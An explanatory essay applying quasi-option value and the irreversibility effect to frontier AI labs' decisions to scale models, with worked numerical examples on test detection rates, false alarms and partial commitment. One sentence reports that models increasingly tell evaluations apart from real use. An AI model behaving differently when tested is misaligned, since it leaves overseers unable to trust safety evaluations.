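# Quasi-Option Value and the Irreversibility Effect in Decisions to Scale AI

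## Deciding whether to scale an AI system before its risks are known

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the extra value of not committing now that comes from being able to use later information in the next decision. Economists formulated it in 1974 for choices such as whether to develop a wild valley, where the loss is permanent and people may learn only afterwards what they have lost. A related result, the irreversibility effect, is that under certain conditions the prospect of better information reduces how much it is best to commit irreversibly today. The companies that build the most capable AI systems repeatedly face a similar choice. They decide whether to build a larger system, or to put an existing one to wider use, before they know everything it can do.

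People inside those companies have started to talk about options themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would be better off with an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most capable systems (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The next month, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that staff of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help with a slowdown plan. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time" (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Keeping such an option means that the benefits of the larger system arrive later or not at all. Whether it is worth keeping depends on quantities that one can at least write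 down.

### What scaling means in late 2026

General-purpose AI systems learn from very large amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules, and they tend to improve when developers train them with more computation ("compute"). According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year.

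Scaling an AI system involves more than larger training runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs. More of the recent gains have come from post-training and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, so a laboratory can make a system much more capable without making it much larger.

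Use comes next, and it also grows in steps. A company can deploy a system internally, for its own staff, or externally, for customers and the public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. OpenAI also announced during 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, according to CTV News.

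A *scaling step* here means a decision to train a larger or more capable AI system, or to widen its use, treated as one commitment. Treating it as one commitment is a simplification, because a laboratory can stop a training run halfway or open a model to a small group of users first. Each stage is then a smaller scaling step that gives the laboratory a chance to learn something before the next.

### Why the decision comes before the knowledge

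Before scaling a system, developers can predict some of the effect on its average performance, which tends to improve by a predictable amount when training compute is multiplied by ten. These predictions rely on "scaling laws", which are regularities that relate compute and model size to performance. According to Bengio and colleagues, they have held across six orders of magnitude of model size.

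But scaling laws predict technical scores, not which particular abilities will appear or what customers will pay for. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Some abilities also improve suddenly, when one might have expected them to improve gradually with model size. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and they may be foreseeable in principle. But decision-makers still face uncertainty, because nobody can yet forecast these jumps reliably.

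In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls the company's large training runs "experiments" whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He adds that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

Testing a finished model before release provides some of the missing knowledge about its risks. It is unclear how much, because test performance does not reliably predict behaviour in the world, and Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Developers therefore keep learning about risks after they have committed to scaling. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top danger level in the company's safety rules. Its researchers had already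 been running experiments on Astra-class models since at least July.

### Expected value, discounting and updating

The tools for this kind of choice are old and fairly simple. *Expected value* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A 90% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of losing 100 has an expected value of 18 − 10 = 8. *Discounting* converts later payoffs into today's terms. At a rate of 10% a year, 110 next year is worth 100 now, which is one reason delaying a good project reduces its value. *Net present value* combines the two by subtracting a project's expected costs from its expected benefits, all in today's terms. At the same 10% rate, a project that costs 90 today and returns 110 next year has a net present value of 100 − 90 = 10.

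A *prior probability* is the probability one assigns to something before seeing a piece of evidence, and a *signal* is the evidence itself. Suppose 20 out of 100 models of a certain kind are dangerous, so the prior probability that any one of them is dangerous is 20%. A test flags half of the dangerous models and never flags a safe one. It therefore flags 10 models and passes the other 90. Of those 90, 10 are dangerous, so the *updated probability* that a model that passes is dangerous is 10 in 90, or about 11%.

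In this example, a pass is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model is safe. A weaker test gives less reassurance. If it caught only one dangerous model in ten, a pass would leave the probability of danger above 18%. The possible updated probabilities average out to the prior, because a 10% chance of ending at 100% and a 90% chance of ending at 11% give an average of 20%. A decision-maker therefore can't expect beforehand that a good test will, on average, make the model look safer or more dangerous, but can expect to choose better once the result is in.

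### Choosing now, learning, choosing again

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) sets out the standard two-date model. At the first date, a decision-maker either acts (x₁ = 1) or holds off (x₁ = 0). Before the second date, the decision-maker learns an unknown quantity θ, such as the value of an ecosystem or the danger of an AI system, and then chooses again (x₂). Acting is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1, but a decision-maker who held off can still choose either option. Welfare is the sum of first-period welfare u₁(x₁) and second-period welfare u₂(x₁, x₂, θ).

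The usual rule of cost-benefit analysis treats this as a choice between now and never. Write E for expected value:

- Acting now: Vⁿ(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]
- Never acting: Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

The net present value is Vⁿ(1) − Vⁿ(0), and the rule is to act if it is positive. Traeger calls a decision-maker who proceeds like this naive. A more careful one notices that holding off today leaves a second choice, to be made with θ in hand, and values it accordingly:

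- Holding off, with learning: Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[the larger of u₂(0, 0, θ) and u₂(0, 1, θ)]

The superscript l stands for learning. Unlike the first rule, the second takes the best second choice for each possible θ before averaging. Acting now has the same value under both rules because it leaves nothing to choose later. Waiting is worth at least as much under the second rule as under the first, and often more. The second rule, to act now only if Vˡ(1) exceeds Vˡ(0), is therefore at least as strict about acting now, and a project with a positive net present value may fail it.

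The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, gives the example of a government that can turn a forest into farmland today or wait. If it waits and finds the forest is highly valuable, perhaps because it holds useful genetic information, keeping the forest gives 320 in total and clearing it late gives 140. If the forest proves ordinary, keeping it gives 60 and clearing it late still gives 140. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing today is worth 200.

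| Choice | Forest valuable | Forest ordinary | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear today | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Keep for ever | 320 | 60 | 190 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 320 (keep) | 140 (clear) | 230 |

Under the usual rule, the government compares 200 with 190 and clears. If it counts the value of what it will learn, it compares 200 with 230 and waits. As the OECD chapter stresses, the decision rule still uses expected values, and the argument holds even for a risk-neutral decision-maker.

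Under both rules, it is better to clear today if the chance that the forest is valuable is below one third, and better not to if it is above about 54%. The rules disagree only between those figures, where clearing comes out ahead in the ordinary calculation, but by less than the value of the lost second choice. People who cite option value as a general reason for caution tend to leave out that it changes a decision only when the case for acting at once is less than overwhelming.

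In the forest example, the benefits of development are certain but the value of preservation is not. When deciding whether to scale an AI system, the main uncertainty is about the effects of scaling, which may bring large benefits or a large loss. The same formulas apply because θ can represent either uncertain quantity.

### Whose payoff counts

These formulas require choosing whose welfare to count. Traeger notes that many applications replace welfare with money payoffs to describe a firm's investment decision. The arithmetic stays the same, but using the firm's payoffs instead of welfare may reverse the answer.

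Suppose a scaling step would bring a laboratory 30 and everybody else 20, but carries a one-in-ten chance of a disaster costing 800. The laboratory is worth 100, so it cannot lose more than that. Its expected value from the step is 30 − 10 = 20, and it goes ahead. For society, including the laboratory, the expected value is 50 − 80 = −30. A perfect test before the step would also be worth less to the laboratory than to society. With the test, the laboratory would proceed nine times in ten and expect 27 instead of 20, so it would pay at most 7 for the result. Society would expect 45 instead of the zero it gets by refusing the step, so it could pay up to 45.

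The figures are invented, but the problem they illustrate, harm that falls on outsiders, is an ordinary one. Bengio and colleagues list it among the market failures in AI: many potential harms fall on third parties and are often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, so companies have too little reason to spend on preventing them. Competition between laboratories makes this worse. A company can also have too little reason to scale, since it does not collect all the benefit of, say, a medical discovery that its system makes possible. If its products are mostly harmless, it might scale less than the public would like.

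Information is also unevenly spread. Developers know what went wrong during training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. A laboratory may thus learn something at the second date that a government does not. The laboratory's own people also make the decision; OpenAI, describing its practice, says they "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The case for waiting has to be based on society's payoff, and the people who decide may or may not have a reason to act on it.

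### The three conditions

According to the OECD chapter, waiting has this extra value only when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility, and the chance to learn more before acting.

Waiting for more information is useful only under uncertainty. A government that already knows whether a forest is valuable can keep or clear it today and would gain nothing from a later survey. For AI, uncertainty is the easiest of the three conditions to accept.

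Without irreversibility, the government could clear the forest now, collect the farm income, and restore the forest at no cost if the survey came back favourable. Real cases lie between full reversibility and full irreversibility. A secondary forest may grow back looking much like the old one but differ ecologically, and the OECD chapter allows for many such intermediate cases. It also matters which act is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Waiting in that dilemma means delaying regulation while companies keep scaling, whereas in the argument about scaling steps it means delaying the step. Anyone who says that option value favours waiting therefore has to specify whether regulation or scaling should wait.

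The last condition is that information arrives in time for someone to use it. If no one ever surveys the forest, a government that waits faces the same even odds at the second date as at the first. It would then do best to keep the forest, for an expected 190, but it could have had 200 by clearing at once. According to the OECD chapter, delay brings no gain when nothing can resolve the ignorance. A survey that arrives after the second decision doesn't help either, nor does one that could not change the choice. For example, the government would keep a valuable forest whether it was worth 320 or 340.

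For AI, the timing requirement is hard to meet. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, by the time a year-long safety study is finished, the largest training runs use about five times as much compute as those it set out to examine. Its findings may still apply to the newer systems, but someone has to show that they do.

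## Quasi-option value: definition and a worked calculation

Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the term quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In their model, a planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The planner initially knows the benefits of development in the first period but not the second, and learns the second-period benefits between the two periods whether or not any land has been developed. Benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop the whole tract or none of it.

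A planner who ignores the information that will arrive later uses today's best estimates for both periods, and so undervalues keeping the land wild. Arrow and Fisher imagined correcting this error with a tax on immediate development. The quasi-option value is the size of the tax that would make this planner see the same difference in value between developing and preserving as a planner who accounts for the later information.

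Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, started from the choice of whether to preserve public forests or destroy them to build a ring highway around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. His name for this, the irreversibility effect, is still used. According to *Man of Merit*, Linnemer's (2026) retrospective on Henry's career, Henry published theory and wrote detailed case studies of environmental decisions during the 1970s.

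Replacing uncertain quantities with their averages is an easy mistake. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of cost-benefit analysts made it, himself included. It is a mistake because the best later choice can differ from case to case, as with the forest. Choosing separately in each case can never do worse, on average, than making one choice for all cases. This follows from Jensen's inequality and is enough to prove that quasi-option value cannot be negative.

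### The decision rule

The forest example compared waiting and learning with never clearing the forest at all. Traeger adds an intermediate case, a decision-maker who knows that the project can be done later but expects to know no more by then:

- Holding off, without learning: Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + the larger of E[u₂(0, 0, θ)] and E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]

The superscript p stands for postponement. This decision-maker averages over θ first and then makes a single second-period choice. Comparing the three values of holding off gives two definitions:

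- Quasi-option value: QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)
- Simple option value: SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

Quasi-option value is the value of new information to someone who will wait anyway. Simple option value is the value of still being able to act later, assuming no new information arrives.

To find out when waiting is better, take the value of waiting with learning minus the value of acting now, and split the difference into three parts:

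Vˡ(0) − Vˡ(1) = [Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)] + [Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)] + [Vⁿ(0) − Vˡ(1)]

The brackets are, in order, the quasi-option value, the simple option value and minus the net present value (NPV). The last of these holds because, as before, Vˡ(1) = Vⁿ(1). Hence:

Advantage of waiting = QOV + SOV − NPV

A decision-maker should act now only if NPV > QOV + SOV. Comparing the net present value with the quasi-option value alone, without the simple option value, can favour acting now when waiting is better. This is because net present value compares acting now with never acting, but someone who waits can still act later.

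Equivalently, waiting is better if the quasi-option value exceeds the cost of delay, NPV − SOV. This cost equals Vⁿ(1) − Vᵖ(0), the amount that somebody who learns nothing from the delay would lose by waiting.

### The base case

Suppose a laboratory can take a scaling step now or one period later, and cannot undo it afterwards. Scaling now brings a benefit of 10 during the first period. After that, the system brings 100 if it is safe (probability 0.9) and loses 400 if it is dangerous (probability 0.1). A laboratory that waits forgoes only the 10. In the second period it can still scale, for the same 100 or −400, or refuse, for 0. These invented figures are payoffs to society as a whole, in today's terms. Suppose also, for now, that the laboratory finds out for certain before the second period whether the system is dangerous.

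| Choice | Safe (0.9) | Dangerous (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale now | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 − 400 = −390 | 60 |
| Never scale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then scale | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 100 (scale) | 0 (refuse) | 90 |

The quasi-option value is 90 − 50 = 40, the simple option value is 50 − 0 = 50, and the net present value is 60 − 0 = 60. Since 40 + 50 is more than 60, the laboratory should wait, which gains it 30 on average. If it had compared the net present value with the quasi-option value alone, it would have scaled, because 60 is more than 40.

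The 40 is the expected value of a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a loss of 400. To get that chance, the laboratory gives up 10 for certain by waiting. Nine times out of ten, it will find that the system was safe all along and that the delay brought no benefit, which may make waiting unpopular even where it is the right policy.

Arrow and Fisher's hypothetical tax also works here. A laboratory that expects to learn nothing compares 60 from scaling now with 50 from waiting, and scales. A tax of 40 on immediate scaling reduces the 60 to 20, so waiting looks better by 30, which is the true difference between 90 and 60. A tax of 11 would also change the decision, but waiting would look better by only 1.

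In one of Traeger's examples, the cost of delay comes entirely from discounting rather than from a lost benefit like the 10. A project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability, so its net present value is 1. Postponing it moves both the cost and the return one period into the future, where each unit is worth only β today. The simple option value is then β and the quasi-option value is β/2. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5β, which is more than the 1 from investing now if β is above two thirds, meaning an interest rate below 50% per period. That is nearly always true for periods of a year.

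### When tests miss some of the danger

No laboratory will learn for certain that a system is safe. Let the *detection rate*, q, be the chance that the laboratory recognises a dangerous system as dangerous before the second decision, and assume for now that there are no false alarms. The laboratory then gets a warning with probability 0.1q and refuses to scale. If it gets no warning, it scales, which is the right decision at any detection rate because scaling in the second period has an expected value of 50 even with no test at all. The value of waiting is:

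Vˡ(0) = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 400 = 50 + 40q

Waiting is worth 50 without learning, and subtracting this from its value with learning gives a quasi-option value of 40q. Delay costs 10, so waiting is better only if q exceeds 0.25.

A detection rate of 0.25 is a low bar. Passing a test with that rate lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 7.7%, and the laboratory gets a warning one time in 40. Such a test is poor, but a slightly better one justifies a delay that costs 10. If delay cost 20, the detection rate would have to exceed one half. At a cost of 40 or more, even a perfect test would not be worth waiting for.

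Only what the laboratory learns because it waits should count towards q. If a test takes an afternoon, the laboratory can run it before deciding today, so the test's result belongs in the prior probability of danger.

False alarms make waiting less attractive. Suppose the test also flags one safe system in ten, and the laboratory refuses to scale those as well. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9. With perfect detection, the quasi-option value falls from 40 to 31, which still easily covers the cost of delay. With a detection rate of one half, it falls from 20 to 11, which leaves little case for waiting. A research programme that raises alarms about safe and dangerous systems alike would therefore add little to the value of waiting, however many dangerous systems it caught.

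### Why the value stops growing as the loss grows

A loss of 400 is only four times the gain from a safe system, and many people think the worst outcomes of AI would be far worse. If the loss is L and detection is again perfect, a laboratory that waits and learns never suffers the loss, so waiting is worth 90 whatever L is. A laboratory that waits without learning expects 90 − 0.1L from scaling in the second period, and does not scale if that is negative. The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it, which is the smaller of 0.1L and 90.

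| Loss (L) | Scale now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 85 | 90 | 5 |
| 400 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| 900 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 2,000 | −100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The value grows with the loss L until L reaches 900, then stays at 90. If L is below 900, a laboratory that learned nothing would scale in the second period, so learning helps because it avoids the loss if the news is bad. If L is above 900, a laboratory that learned nothing would not scale, so bad news changes nothing. Good news lets it collect the 100 it would otherwise have turned down, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 however large L is.

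*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) derives the same result in financial terms. A *put* is the right to sell something at a fixed price, which protects its owner if the value falls. A *call* is the right to buy at a fixed price, which lets its owner gain if the value rises. Quasi-option value is the value of a put or a call on the same project, whichever is smaller. In the base case, the put is the right to avoid the dangerous outcome, worth 0.1L, and the call is the right to take the safe one, worth 90.

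It also follows that information is worth most when the decision is close. If the loss is again 400 and the probability of danger varies instead, the quasi-option value rises from zero to a peak of 80 at a probability of 20%, where scaling in the second period has an expected value of zero. It then falls as danger becomes more likely.

The quasi-option value in this example never exceeds 90, even if the permanent loss from AI is enormous. The advantage of waiting over scaling now, 0.1L − 10, keeps growing with the loss, but for very large losses it grows because scaling now has a very low expected value. Somebody who believes that a scaling step has a 10% chance of causing human extinction can therefore argue against it using ordinary expected value alone.

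If the test catches only half of dangerous systems, the quasi-option value rises to 45 when L is 900, then falls to 30 at 1,200 and to zero at 1,800. Above 1,800, so much risk remains after a pass that the laboratory would still refuse to scale, so the test can't change its decision. If L were 100,000, the test would have no value unless it caught more than 99.1% of dangerous systems. So in the cases that worry people most, where the loss would be very large, delay has a quasi-option value only if it produces very strong evidence of safety. With weaker evidence, the laboratory would wait indefinitely. That may well be the right decision, but it would be justified by the expected loss rather than by anything the laboratory could learn.

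These thresholds depend on the 10% probability of danger. If the probability were 0.1%, scaling without further information would remain attractive until the loss reached 99,900, and the quasi-option value would keep growing up to that point. The cap therefore matters less to someone who thinks disaster is very unlikely.

### Freeman's objection

In 1984 the economist Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value can be negative. In his model, as in the base case, development brings a known immediate benefit, followed by an uncertain gain or loss. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* that Freeman had mistaken Vˡ(0) − Vˡ(1), the whole advantage of waiting over acting now, for quasi-option value.

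That advantage can be negative. If the first-period benefit of scaling were 50 instead of 10, scaling now would be worth 100. Waiting would still be worth 90, so its advantage would be −10, and Freeman would have reported a quasi-option value of −10. The original definition still gives 90 − 50 = 40, because neither of those two values includes the first-period benefit.

Fisher and Hanemann were right about the definition, but the decision depends on Freeman's number. In this version of the example, the laboratory should scale now, even though the step is irreversible, better information is coming, and the quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the 1974 paper never denied this. In the passage they quote from it, irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, and one then balances them against its costs "in the usual way". A positive quasi-option value justifies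 waiting only if it is larger than the cost of delay.

The value can also be zero. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) proves this for the case in which no possible news would change the decision, as in the forest example.

Fisher and Hanemann also conceded that their conclusions do not apply when only development itself produces the information. They accepted Freeman's remark that quasi-option value is "not a magnitude which can be estimated separately", since it results from analysing the whole decision properly. An analyst who has already calculated that waiting is worth 90 and then adds 40 for "option value" has counted the same thing twice.

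### A rough estimate from a Mexican cornfield

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, tried to estimate quasi-option value using a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year, but this plant is perennial, so a successful hybrid of the two could make corn cheaper to grow. Developing the land might have wiped the plant out before anyone knew what it was worth.

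The example is partly hypothetical. It assumes a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it would, up to $7 billion. The paper admits to "cheating" because the discovery had already happened when it was written.

Expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from development, about four times the $0.763 billion from preservation. The quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion, because there was some chance that preservation would turn out to be the better use of the land. A planner who ignored this value would develop at once if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by any amount, while one who counted it would require them to be more than $0.328 billion higher.

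In this example, the quasi-option value is about a tenth of the expected future benefit of development. It would be unwise to apply this proportion to AI, but the calculation shows that an estimate requires a probability distribution for the benefits of each choice and some idea of what research would reveal. People disagree about both for AI systems.

### Other things called option value

Economists were already using "option value" for something else before 1974. Graham-Tomasi recounts that Burton Weisbrod introduced the term in 1964 for the amount people would pay, above the expected value of using something, to make sure it stays available. Suppose someone has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to visit a park and would value the visit at 50. The expected value is 5. If the person would pay 6 today for guaranteed access, Weisbrod's option value is 1.

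That 1 is a kind of insurance premium. It depends on the person's attitude to risk, and nobody in the example learns anything or makes a second decision. Fisher notes that economists now generally agree this premium can be positive or negative. It may be negative if, for example, people would visit the park only in years when they are well off, because they would also have to pay a fixed fee in years when they are poor. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their concept from this one, but later writers often dropped it, so readers have to check which concept a writer means by the "option value" of a forest or a pause.

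The *Dixit-Pindyck option value* comes from a 1994 book on business investment by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It is the net gain from being able to choose between now and later, with learning, over a choice between now and never. In Traeger's notation:

DPOV = the larger of Vˡ(1) and Vˡ(0), minus the larger of Vⁿ(1) and Vⁿ(0)

In the base case this is 90 − 60 = 30. If the value is positive, the decision-maker should wait. If it is zero, the ordinary net present value rule correctly determines whether to act now or never.

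The book's example is a factory that costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 now, and from next year it will sell for either 100 or 300, with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, building now is worth 600. Waiting a year without learning the new price is worth 545, and waiting and learning it is worth 773. The quasi-option value is therefore about 227, and the Dixit-Pindyck option value is 173.

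Fisher argued that the two concepts are equivalent, which would have let environmental economists use the mathematics of financial options. His proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the first-period terms. The terms cancel only if waiting is better both with and without learning. In the base case, waiting is better with learning (90 against 60), but scaling now is better without it (60 against 50). The first-period benefit of 10 therefore appears on only one side and does not cancel, so the result is 30 instead of 40.

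Mensink and Requate corrected the argument in 2005, and Fisher conceded the point. In Traeger's restatement of their formula, the Dixit-Pindyck value equals the quasi-option value plus a "pure postponement value", Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(1), which is the gain or loss from delay when nobody learns anything. Here the postponement value is 50 − 60 = −10, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 40 − 10 = 30. The formula assumes that waiting is best with learning and that acting now is better than never acting. When acting now is best even with learning, the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, because the decision-maker can leave the option to wait unused.

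The *value of information in the whole problem* is the highest expected payoff with learning minus the highest expected payoff without it, choosing the best first step in each case. A laboratory that will never learn does best to scale now, for an expected payoff of 60, while one that will learn does best to wait, for 90. Learning is therefore worth 30 to a laboratory that is free to choose its first step, and 40 to one that has already committed to waiting.

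The value of information is a lower bound on quasi-option value, though the relationship has caused some confusion. The abstract of Hanemann (1989), *Information and the concept of option value*, describes quasi-option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information in the overall problem, which is easy to misread as an upper bound. Fisher and Hanemann explained the reasoning the same year, and Fisher and Krutilla (1983) had already reached the same conclusion in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*. If the decision-maker would wait with or without the information, the two values are equal. If the decision-maker would wait only because of the information, the information is worth less than the quasi-option value, because it must first offset the advantage that acting now would have without it. If the decision-maker would act now either way, the information is worth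 nothing, but the quasi-option value may still be positive.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* nevertheless claims that Hanemann was wrong about the floor. The claim rests on treating the value of information and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the same thing. They are equal in the base case, but changing the first-period payoff from scaling pulls them apart:

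| First-period payoff | Scale now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (base case) | 60 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 | 30 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

A laboratory might have a first-period payoff of −20 if it had to buy scarce chips this year at a price that will fall next year. Waiting would then be better even if nobody learned anything. The Dixit-Pindyck value includes this gain from delay and so exceeds the quasi-option value, but the value of information does neither. Hanemann's floor holds in all three rows.

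The quasi-option value is 40 in all three rows, although the best decision is to wait in two and to scale in the third. The 2015 paper regards this as a serious defect, because a measure that does not respond to the benefits of acting today is little use for deciding whether to act today. Adding the simple option value corrects the problem, but the paper argues that one may as well calculate the Dixit-Pindyck value directly. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is the more straightforward guide to a decision, but thinks that the quasi-option value and the simple option value are more useful for understanding the trade-off.

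Traeger's reason seems better for scaling decisions. Two people who disagree about whether a laboratory should wait may disagree about how much it would learn or about what the delay would cost, and a single figure of 30 doesn't show which. The quasi-option value of 40 and the delay cost of 10 are separate estimates that rest on different evidence.

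## The irreversibility effect and the conditions it needs

So far, the laboratory in the base case could only take the whole scaling step or wait. A real laboratory also decides how large a training run to pay for and how many people should get a new model first. When a laboratory can choose how much to commit, the question is whether the prospect of better information makes the best first commitment smaller.

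Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a short proof that better information never favours acting sooner in all-or-nothing decisions, because it can raise the value of waiting but not the value of acting irreversibly. Decisions about how much to do are harder to analyse, and Hanemann noted in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about all-or-nothing decisions need modifying for them.

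Compare two versions of the same decision, with identical payoffs and prior probabilities, that differ only in how informative the signal before the second choice is. Let x* be the best first commitment with the more informative signal and x** the best with the less informative one. The irreversibility effect holds if x* ≤ x**. This result is about expected learning and does not imply that riskier projects should be smaller.

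### Taking part of a scaling step

Suppose the laboratory can take any share x of the step now, from 0 to 1, and in the second period can increase the share but not reduce it. It then gains 100 times the final share if the system is safe, or loses 400 times the final share if it is dangerous. The first-period benefit has diminishing returns, with a share x bringing 10(2x − x²). The full step still brings 10, but half of it brings 7.5. If the first-period benefit were also proportional to x, the best share would always be 0 or 1, as in Arrow and Fisher's model.

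With a detection rate of q and no false alarms, a laboratory that gets no warning completes the step, whatever share it took at first. A laboratory that gets a warning, which happens with probability 0.1q, is stuck with x and loses 400x. Its total expected payoff is:

10(2x − x²) + 50 + 40q − 40qx

Increasing the first share x slightly adds benefit at a rate of 20(1 − x) and loss at a rate of 40q. The best share is therefore 1 − 2q, or zero once q reaches one half.

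| Detection rate (q) | Best first share (x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 |

In the all-or-nothing version, the laboratory switched from scaling fully to waiting when the detection rate passed 0.25. Here it reduces the first step gradually as the test improves. A laboratory that commits nothing gains 40q from learning, the quasi-option value found earlier. If it commits a share early, it loses the same share of that gain.

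### What counts as better information

Raising the detection rate without adding false alarms clearly improves a test. To compare signals in general, Epstein uses a definition from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is *more informative* than another if every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs and options, is at least as well off with it as with the other.

An equivalent definition uses what Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, call a "garbling machine", which adds noise unrelated to the truth. One signal is less informative than another if such a machine could produce it from the other. Suppose a test catches half of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one, but a clerk loses half of the warnings at random. The detection rate falls to 0.25. Nobody could do better with the remaining warnings than with the full results, because anyone who has the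 full results could discard half of the warnings at random.

The laboratory's beliefs afterwards also differ. With the full results, it has a 5% chance of becoming certain of danger and a 95% chance of ending with a probability of danger of about 5.3%. With the clerk's version, it has a 2.5% chance of becoming certain and a 97.5% chance of ending at about 7.7%. Both sets of beliefs average to the prior of 10%, but the full results, which are more informative, spread them further apart.

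Many pairs of tests have no ranking of this kind. One such pair is a sensitive test that catches every dangerous system but also flags one safe system in five, and the test that catches half of dangerous systems and raises no false alarms. If the loss from a dangerous system is 200, the sensitive test is worth 2 to a laboratory that waits, and the other is worth 10. If the loss is 2,000, the sensitive test is worth 72 and the other is worth nothing, because scaling would be too risky even after a pass.

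None of these economists wrote about AI, so applying their conditions to training runs is an inference. If the conditions do apply, a laboratory cannot invoke the irreversibility effect merely because next year's evaluations will catch more of the dangerous systems. If those evaluations also raise more false alarms, they may not be more informative in Blackwell's sense, and then the laboratory cannot use the theory to decide whether to make its next run smaller.

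### Epstein's theorem

Let J(x, p) be the best expected second-period payoff for a decision-maker who has committed x and holds beliefs p. Its slope in x, written Jₓ, is the amount that a little more commitment today adds to the second-period payoff, or subtracts from it. Epstein's theorem has three parts:

- If Jₓ is concave in p, better information lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₓ is convex in p, better information raises the best x or leaves it unchanged.
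- If Jₓ is neither, the sign is open, and some improvements in information raise x while others lower it.

A function is concave if its graph bends downwards, so its average value falls when its inputs spread out around the same mean. A convex function bends upwards, so the same spread raises its average value.

To see why the first part is true, start from the best commitment with the weaker signal. At that point, the marginal benefit today exactly offsets the average marginal loss tomorrow. Write u(x) for the first-period payoff, p′ for the beliefs that the weaker signal may produce, and p for those that the stronger one may produce:

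u′(x**) + E[Jₓ(x**, p′)] = 0

The stronger signal spreads the beliefs further apart. If Jₓ is concave, its average falls:

E[Jₓ(x**, p)] ≤ E[Jₓ(x**, p′)]

With the stronger signal, a little more commitment at x** therefore leaves the total payoff unchanged or lowers it. Epstein assumes that the total payoff has a single peak, so the peak is at x** or below. The proof for convex slopes is the same with the inequality reversed.

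The base case satisfies the first condition. If p is the probability of danger, each unit of the final share is worth 100(1 − p) − 400p = 100 − 500p in the second period, a linear function of p. When p is below 20%, this is positive. The laboratory completes the step, and the share it took earlier makes no difference to the second-period payoff. When p is above 20%, the laboratory would prefer a share of zero but is stuck with x, and each unit of x costs it 500p − 100. Hence:

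Jₓ = the smaller of 0 and 100 − 500p

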